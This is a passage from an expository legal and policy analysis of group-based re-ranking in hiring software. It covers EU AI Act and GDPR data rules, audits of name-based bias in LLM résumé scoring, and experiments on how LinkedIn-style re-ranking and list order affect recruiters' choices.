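The EU's AI Act of 2024 regulates hiring software without waiting for a complaint, and classes software that filters applications or evaluates candidates as high-risk. Under Article 10, the provider, usually the vendor, must examine its training, validation and testing data for biases that could lead to unlawful discrimination, and take appropriate measures to detect, prevent and mitigate them. The data must be relevant, sufficiently representative and as free of errors as possible. Another article requires providers of systems that keep learning in use to reduce the risk of feedback loops, which can arise when a model is trained on recruiters' clicks on its own ranking as new evidence of quality.

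These duties were to apply from August 2, 2026, but amendments adopted that year postponed them to December 2, 2027 for recruitment systems. Software already on the market by then is largely exempt unless its design changes significantly, although systems for public authorities must comply by August 2030. The existing ban on indirect discrimination applies in the meantime, so employers cannot use the delay as a defence against B2.

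Article 10 does not authorise a group minimum. It concerns the data developers use to build and test a model, and its natural remedies are better labels, more cases from a poorly covered group, or a different model. According to its preamble, the Act leaves discrimination law unaffected. If *Abrahamsson* forbids putting B2 ahead of a better-qualified A4, a vendor therefore cannot justify doing so by calling re-ranking a way to meet the Act's separate duty to reduce risks to fundamental rights.

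*Algorithmic Bias and Discrimination in High-Risk AI Systems* (Deman, 2026), a student paper from the University of Vienna, reaches a similar conclusion about the AI Act as a whole. Deman reads the Act as product-safety law that regulates bias, which she treats as a technical matter of systematic errors, and leaves the legal judgment of discrimination to the existing directives. She also finds a gap in how the Act deals with bias that emerges only after a system is in use. She slightly overstates the separation between bias and discrimination, since Article 10 refers explicitly to discrimination prohibited by EU law, and a vendor cannot look for that without some view of what the directives forbid. Her distinction still explains why a vendor could satisfy the Act and its customer could still lose to either A4 or B2.

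### Data on ethnic origin and on sex

To find a gap in outcomes between groups, the vendor has to know each candidate's group. American employers commonly ask applicants to state their race and sex on a voluntary form, and keep the answers from whoever makes the hiring decision. In the EU, Article 9 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) prohibits processing data that reveal racial or ethnic origin unless an exception applies. The article also covers other kinds of data, including data on religion, political opinions, trade union membership, health and sexual orientation.

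Explicit consent is one exception to the GDPR's ban on processing sensitive data, but consent must be free, and an applicant may reasonably fear that refusing will lose her the job. A voluntary survey after the decision, with answers the recruiter never sees, is easier to defend. Other exceptions need a basis in EU or national law. The ban also covers ethnic origin guessed from names. In a 2022 case about officials' declarations of interests in Lithuania, the European Court of Justice held that data that reveal a sensitive fact only by inference, such as a partner's name that indicates sexual orientation, receive the same protection.

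The AI Act adds a narrow exception that lets a provider of a high-risk system process sensitive data where strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. The provider must show that other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be enough. It must also restrict access and reuse, keep the data from other parties, record why it needed them, and delete them once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends. The 2026 amendments moved this permission into a new Article 4a and extended it to others, including employers that use such systems. Because Article 4a is in the Act's general chapter, which already applies, a provider can probably rely on it before Article 10's duties begin.

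A developer can test and retrain a model within these limits. A modest sample is enough to detect a gap as wide as the one in the example. If 60 volunteers from group A and 40 from group B have selection rates of 66.7 percent and 25 percent, the difference is about four times its standard error, which would very rarely happen by chance. A narrower gap, of 52 percent against 47 percent, would take about 1,600 volunteers to establish at the usual 5 percent significance level. The developer can delete the labels after the test. However, volunteers may differ from the applicants who decline.

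Enforcing a group minimum requires a group label for every candidate each time the software sorts a list. That is hard to call strictly necessary when a sample would allow the developer to repair the model, and the labels are hard to delete when the next search will need them. A vendor could reply that its ranking stays biased until the software corrects it, so the correction is never finished, but this would turn a permission written for exceptional use into a permanent one. The rule against passing the data on is another obstacle, since employers would have to send candidates' ethnic labels to the vendor that ranks them.

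Article 22 of the GDPR also restricts decisions made solely by automated means. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the European Court of Justice held that producing a score can itself be such a decision if another company relies heavily on it. A ranking that determines which candidates a recruiter sees could also qualify. The software could then use ethnic origin only with the candidate's explicit consent or under a law that serves a substantial public interest.

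Article 9 of the GDPR does not list sex among its special categories of data. The list derives from a 1981 Council of Europe treaty that gave special protection to data on matters such as racial origin, political opinions and health. States and employers across Europe routinely record people's sex, and they need it to run parental leave schemes and meet gender-balance targets for company boards. Because sex is not on the list, a vendor needs only an ordinary legal basis to process it, such as a legitimate interest in checking its product, though it must still collect no more than it needs and protect what it collects. The vendor can measure the gap between men and women in every candidate ranking, while the gap for an ethnic minority may stay unknown for years.

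National law can narrow or widen that difference. The French Constitutional Council ruled in 2007 that official studies of diversity may not be based on ethnic origin or race, though they may use objective facts such as place of birth. Dutch law has an exception for positive action that lets an employer process data on ethnic origin to give a disadvantaged minority a preferential position. The processing must be necessary for that purpose, the data must concern the birthplace of the candidate, their parents or their grandparents or use other criteria set by law, and the candidate must not have objected in writing. A Dutch employer could meet all these conditions, re-rank its list, and still lose to A4, because permission to process the data does not make the preference lawful.

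## Evidence on biased rankings and on what re-ranking changes

An employer that moves B2 above A4 is in a much stronger position if its model underrates group B, and A4's complaint is more serious if the lost place would have led to a job. To test for bias, researchers give a language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, similar résumés under different names and compare the scores. To test how rankings affect hiring choices, they change the order or mix of a candidate list and record whom people choose. Several recent models favour the groups that re-ranking usually helps, which weakens the case for re-ranking by default.

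### Scoring résumés under different names

An, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Gender and Racial Biases in Large Language Models*, generated about 361,000 résumés for 20 entry-level jobs and had OpenAI's GPT-3.5 score each from 0 to 100. They drew work experience, education and skills at random from real-world data, then added a name that signalled the candidate's sex and race. With so many résumés, the groups are equally qualified on average, so any gap in their average scores must come from the names.

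Compared with white men, Black women scored 0.38 points higher, white women 0.22 points higher and Black men 0.30 points lower. With a cutoff of 80 points, about 35 percent of candidates would pass. A Black woman would be 1.7 percentage points more likely to pass than a similar white man, a white woman 1.4 points more likely, and a Black man 1.4 points less likely. PNAS Nexus published an expanded version in 2025 that covered four more models. The researchers' summary, *AI hiring tools exhibit complex gender and racial biases* (VoxDev, 2025), reports that all five models gave women higher scores than white men and most gave Black men lower ones.

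Counting Black men and women as one group hides most of the penalty for Black men, because Black candidates as a whole scored only 0.07 points below white candidates. A group minimum for Black candidates would therefore be poorly targeted, because it moves up the highest-scoring Black candidates first. With this model, those candidates are more likely to be women than men, and the women already benefit from their names.

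The gaps are also much smaller than those on the ten-candidate list. On that list's scale of 0 to 1, the average penalty for Black men is .003, and adding .003 to every B score would not change anyone's rank. If 35 percent of white men passed the 80-point cutoff, 33.6 percent of Black men would pass, a ratio of 0.96. When thousands apply, that difference can keep many people from getting an interview, but a ratio of 0.375 would need another explanation.

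Some candidates may have lost much more than the average, though. GPT-3.5 mostly gave scores in multiples of five, so the average penalty of 0.30 points could mean that about 6 in 100 Black men lost five points and the rest lost nothing. Five points is .05 on the list's scale, enough to put B2 behind A4. A bonus for every B candidate would then help those six but overcorrect the scores of the other 94.

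### Models that favour women or minority candidates

Other audits have found bias against different groups. Wilson and Caliskan (2024), in *Gender, Race, and Intersectional Bias in Resume Screening via Language Model Retrieval*, found a strong preference for white and male names. Brookings reports that white-associated names did better in 85.1 percent of their tests and Black-associated names in 8.6 percent. The tools favoured female-associated names only 11 percent of the time, according to HR Dive. These percentages measure how often a group was favoured, not by how much, so they do not mean the effect was many times larger than the one An and colleagues found.

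Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, tested 14 models released between May 2023 and April 2026. They used about 6,000 real US job postings and built pairs of candidates who were identical except that one had a name typical of Black Americans and the other a name typical of white Americans. Each model answered yes or no on whether to invite each candidate to a phone interview. GPT-3.5, the only model from 2023, invited white-named candidates 2.12 percentage points more often, although both candidates got the same answer in 94 percent of the pairs.

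Of the 13 newer models, nine significantly favoured Black names over white names, by 0.37 to 3.01 points, and four showed no significant gap. Ten of the 12 newer models that Gao and colleagues tested for gender bias favoured women, by up to 5.8 points. GPT-5.4-mini, from March 2026, showed no significant gap by race or gender. For comparison, the paper cites a field experiment with about 83,000 applications to 108 large US companies, in which employers called back white-named applicants 1.6 points more often. Gao and colleagues describe their results as a reversal between generations of models, but a single model is weak evidence about the 2023 generation.

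Gaebler, Goel and colleagues, in *Auditing large language models*, also found that models slightly favoured women and non-white candidates. They suspect the cause is post-training, when developers adjust a model's behaviour, partly to remove bias. But the pattern varies between models from the same company. In *FAIRE* (2025), GPT-4o scored résumés with Asian names 0.29 points higher than the original résumés, while the largest gap for the smaller GPT-4o-mini was 0.03. *Fairness Is Not Enough* (2025) compares named résumés with nameless copies. One version of Claude scored a well-qualified candidate higher with a Black, Hispanic or white name than with no name, while a version of Gemini scored an underqualified candidate lower with a name from any of these groups. Such shifts leave the ranking unchanged if they are equal for every group.

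Even audits of the same model can conflict. An and colleagues found that GPT-3.5 favoured women, while Gao and colleagues found that it favoured men by 1.92 points. One team asked the model for a score and the other asked for a yes or no. *Asking an AI for salary negotiation advice is a matter of concern* describes a similar conflict between two earlier audits of one version of ChatGPT. One found extensive bias by race and gender, while the other found no bias by race or gender but did find discrimination by pregnancy status and political affiliation.

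Kim and Eisler cite the study by An and colleagues as evidence that algorithms give consistent results, and describe it as 500 iterations of evaluation. In the 2024 version of the study, however, the model scored each résumé once, and the researchers then analysed 500 random subsamples of the scores. The subsampling shows that a few unusual résumés did not produce the gap, but not that the model would give the same résumé the same score twice.

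Published audits therefore give an employer little basis for assuming that women or minority candidates need help. If group B is women and the software uses a model that already favours female names, a group minimum adds to their advantage. A4, a man, could then have a claim even against the original ranking. A US employer that relies on the "strong basis in evidence" standard would need to test its own software with its own prompt and job descriptions. In the EU, B2 could rely on published research only if it covered a similar system and supported her case.

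### What a matched résumé cannot reveal

A matched-pair test addresses a question close to the one courts ask about direct discrimination and disparate treatment. If the software accepts a candidate under one name and rejects the same candidate under another, the name made the difference. Showing this doesn't require knowing whether the candidate would have been good at the job.

The method also cannot show whether a model's scores are accurate, because the invented candidates never start work and so have no performance to compare with their scores. A model that assigned scores at random would pass the audit as long as names had no effect on average. The audit misses any penalty for what a résumé contains, because both résumés in a pair have the same contents. If a model deducts .05 for a career gap, both copies lose .05 and the audit finds no bias, even though far more women than men may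 have such gaps.

An employer would have to compare the job performance of workers in both groups to find out whether a model underrates group B. If B workers with scores of .82 performed as well as A workers with scores of .87, this would support a correction of .05. The comparison is difficult because employers only see how the people they hire perform, and low-scoring candidates who get hired have often impressed someone in another way. An employer could reduce this problem by interviewing and hiring a few people at random from further down the list. It would also need a measure of performance other than supervisors' ratings.

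An employer that finds a gap caused by names can simply remove the names before the model processes the résumés, although other details may still act as proxies for a candidate's group. *FAIRE* found significant racial differences, especially on subjective criteria such as cultural fit, so dropping those criteria might also help. An employer that could have fixed its model in these ways would struggle to justify a group minimum.

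In most of these audits, researchers told general-purpose models to act as recruiters. Commercial ranking software may use other models, and a vendor may have trained it on recruiters' past choices. An and colleagues add that their résumés were simpler and more uniform than real ones, and that results for entry-level jobs may not apply to senior posts.

### LinkedIn's live test

In 2018, Geyik and colleagues tested LinkedIn's re-ranking on hundreds of thousands of recruiters for three weeks. Half saw lists re-ranked by gender and half saw lists in order of score. The share of searches in which neither sex fell below its minimum rose from 33 to 95 percent. In the first 100 places, the worse-represented sex averaged about 99 percent of its target share, up from about 77 percent. Neither the number of messages recruiters sent nor the number candidates answered positively changed significantly.

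LinkedIn presented this as good news because representation improved without hurting its business. The result is weaker evidence about what happened to the candidates, since the paper reports total messages but not how many went to women. If women received more, men must have received fewer, because the total hardly changed. If women did not receive more, the re-ranking changed the lists without changing whom recruiters contacted. The test also did not track interviews or hires.

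The steady reply rate somewhat supports the argument that promoted candidates were about as suitable as those they displaced, which would matter under EU law's requirement of substantially equal merit. But a positive reply shows only that the candidate is interested in the job. Recruiters could also have scrolled past promoted candidates who did not suit them.

The evidence is better on why LinkedIn's rankings were lopsided. MIT Technology Review's *LinkedIn's job-matching AI was biased. The company's solution?* (2021) explains that LinkedIn's algorithms ranked people partly by how likely they were to apply for a job or answer a recruiter. This favored men, because they often pursue new jobs more aggressively. Recruiters have good reason to care whether people reply, but willingness to reply doesn't show that someone can do the job. LinkedIn could have given this part of the score less weight,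 which would have been a form of model replacement. Instead, it built a second program to counteract the first one's results.

### Whether LinkedIn still re-ranks

The 2019 system may no longer work as LinkedIn described it. In *An External Fairness Evaluation of LinkedIn Talent Search*, Behzad, Devic and colleagues (2025) collected the rankings of about 26,000 candidates between December 2024 and May 2025, without LinkedIn's knowledge. They focused on searches for which they could retrieve all or nearly all of the results. In nearly all of these searches, women held a smaller share of the first 25 places than of the whole list. The gap had almost disappeared by about the 75th place.

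This is hard to reconcile with the 2019 rule. If 40 percent of the people on a list are women, the rule guarantees them at least 10 of the first 25 places. Rounding allows a shortfall of less than one person at any point, so it can't explain a large gap across the first page.

Behzad and colleagues could not see LinkedIn's code, and their results have other possible explanations. They used Recruiter Lite, a cheaper version of the product that hides the details of people outside the account holder's network. LinkedIn might also calculate its target from a different pool of candidates. They guessed each person's sex mostly from first names, although the guesses matched their own reading of profiles in 95 percent of the cases they checked. LinkedIn does not appear to have said publicly whether it has kept or withdrawn the system. In 2023 it described an approach that includes fixes that do not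 rely on demographic data, and cautious use of such data where it considers this justified.

In August 2022 LinkedIn announced a different feature, Diversity Nudges, which alerts recruiters when the gender balance of a talent pool is uneven (Thier, 2022, *Corporate America is still too male*) and suggests ways to broaden the search. In an example from SHRM, an association of human resources professionals, a recruiter looking for an electrical engineer might see a suggestion to add data analysis to the list of skills. Such suggestions widen recruitment without re-ranking candidates. Behzad and colleagues saw no nudges in their searches.

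### What happens when the shortlist changes

In *What You See Is What You Get?*, Peng, Nushi and colleagues (2019) tested how a shortlist's gender balance affected the choices of more than 4,900 online participants. Each participant read eight short profiles of people in one of 14 professions and picked four to recommend to a friend. The researchers wrote profiles of similar quality and randomly assigned them male or female names and pronouns. Each shortlist had two, four or six women.

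When half the candidates were women, participants showed no significant gender bias in ten of the professions. Women made up 53 percent of their choices for software engineers, although women held only 19 percent of such jobs. Preferences persisted in the other four professions, where women received 60 percent of the choices for gynaecologists and 58 percent for nannies, but 47 percent for urologists and 45 percent for dermatologists.

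In seven professions, including software engineering and plumbing, participants showed no gender bias, regardless of the shortlist's gender balance. If participants choose four candidates from such a shortlist of eight, replacing two of the men with women means that they choose, on average, one more woman and one fewer man. This supports A4's argument that a place on the screen has value. It does not show what happens when the promoted candidates are weaker, because the researchers made all the profiles equally strong.

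In *Marschall*, the European Court of Justice assumed that employers tend to prefer men over equally qualified women. Peng and colleagues found little sign of this preference in most of the professions they tested. But their participants were not employers, had no stake in the outcome and may have guessed the purpose of the study. The field experiment that Gao and colleagues cite shows that real employers can treat equally qualified applicants differently, at least by race.

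### What happens when only the order changes

Sühr, Hilgard and Lakkaraju (2020), in *Does Fair Ranking Improve Minority Outcomes?*, tested LinkedIn's algorithm on 1,079 online participants. They used real workers' records from TaskRabbit, a site where people hire help for odd jobs, and gave the workers new names. For each of three types of job, participants saw a list of seven men and three women and ranked their top four choices. The lists followed TaskRabbit's order, a random order or the order produced by LinkedIn's algorithm with a 42 percent target for women. On a list where women had been eighth, ninth and tenth, the algorithm would move them to third, fifth and eighth.

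| Job | First choices who were women: TaskRabbit order | Random order | Re-ranked | All four choices who were women: TaskRabbit order | Random order | Re-ranked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moving | 10.3% | 22.0% | 27.7% | 23.3% | 27.3% | 28.5% |
| Event staffing | 15.6% | 22.3% | 28.7% | 29.9% | 30.5% | 32.4% |
| Shopping | 20.7% | 24.5% | 27.8% | 28.5% | 31.3% | 32.9% |

Re-ranking brought women's share of first choices close to their 30 percent share of the candidates. It had less effect on who was among the four candidates chosen. It also worked for men when the researchers swapped the sexes so that men were the minority.

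Random order produced about two-thirds of the gain in first choices for moving jobs and about half for the other two types of job. An employer could therefore get part of the benefit without considering candidates' sex. The employer could draw lots only among candidates with nearly equal scores, as Salem and colleagues propose, because shuffling the whole list would discard the scores.

The order of the list affected participants' choices even though all ten candidates fitted on one page. The regression that Sühr and colleagues report implies that, after allowing for workers' records and sex, moving one place down reduced a candidate's odds of being the first choice by about 22 percent. On this estimate, dropping from third to fourth reduces A3's odds even though A3 stays on the recruiter's screen. Dropping from fourth to sixth would reduce A4's odds by about 39 percent if the recruiter saw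 the whole list. The real loss would probably be greater, because A4 drops off the screen and the experiment had no cutoff.

Participants' choices depended on more than the order, however. Re-ranking raised women's share of all four choices by about 7 percentage points on average on a list where men and women had similar records, but by about 4 points on a list where the men had completed far more jobs. On that second list, women still received less than 30 percent of the choices after re-ranking.

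An EU employer could use this as evidence that people still judge the candidates for themselves, and cite *Badeck*, which treated an interview as an opportunity and not a final result. A4 could reply that the order of the list changed many first choices, which matters when an employer can hire only one person. But participants spent only about six minutes on three lists, and a recruiter who interviews candidates learns far more about them. A vendor could measure the effect on real recruiters by randomly varying the order of candidates with nearly equal scores, regardless of group, and recording whom recruiters contact, interview and hire.
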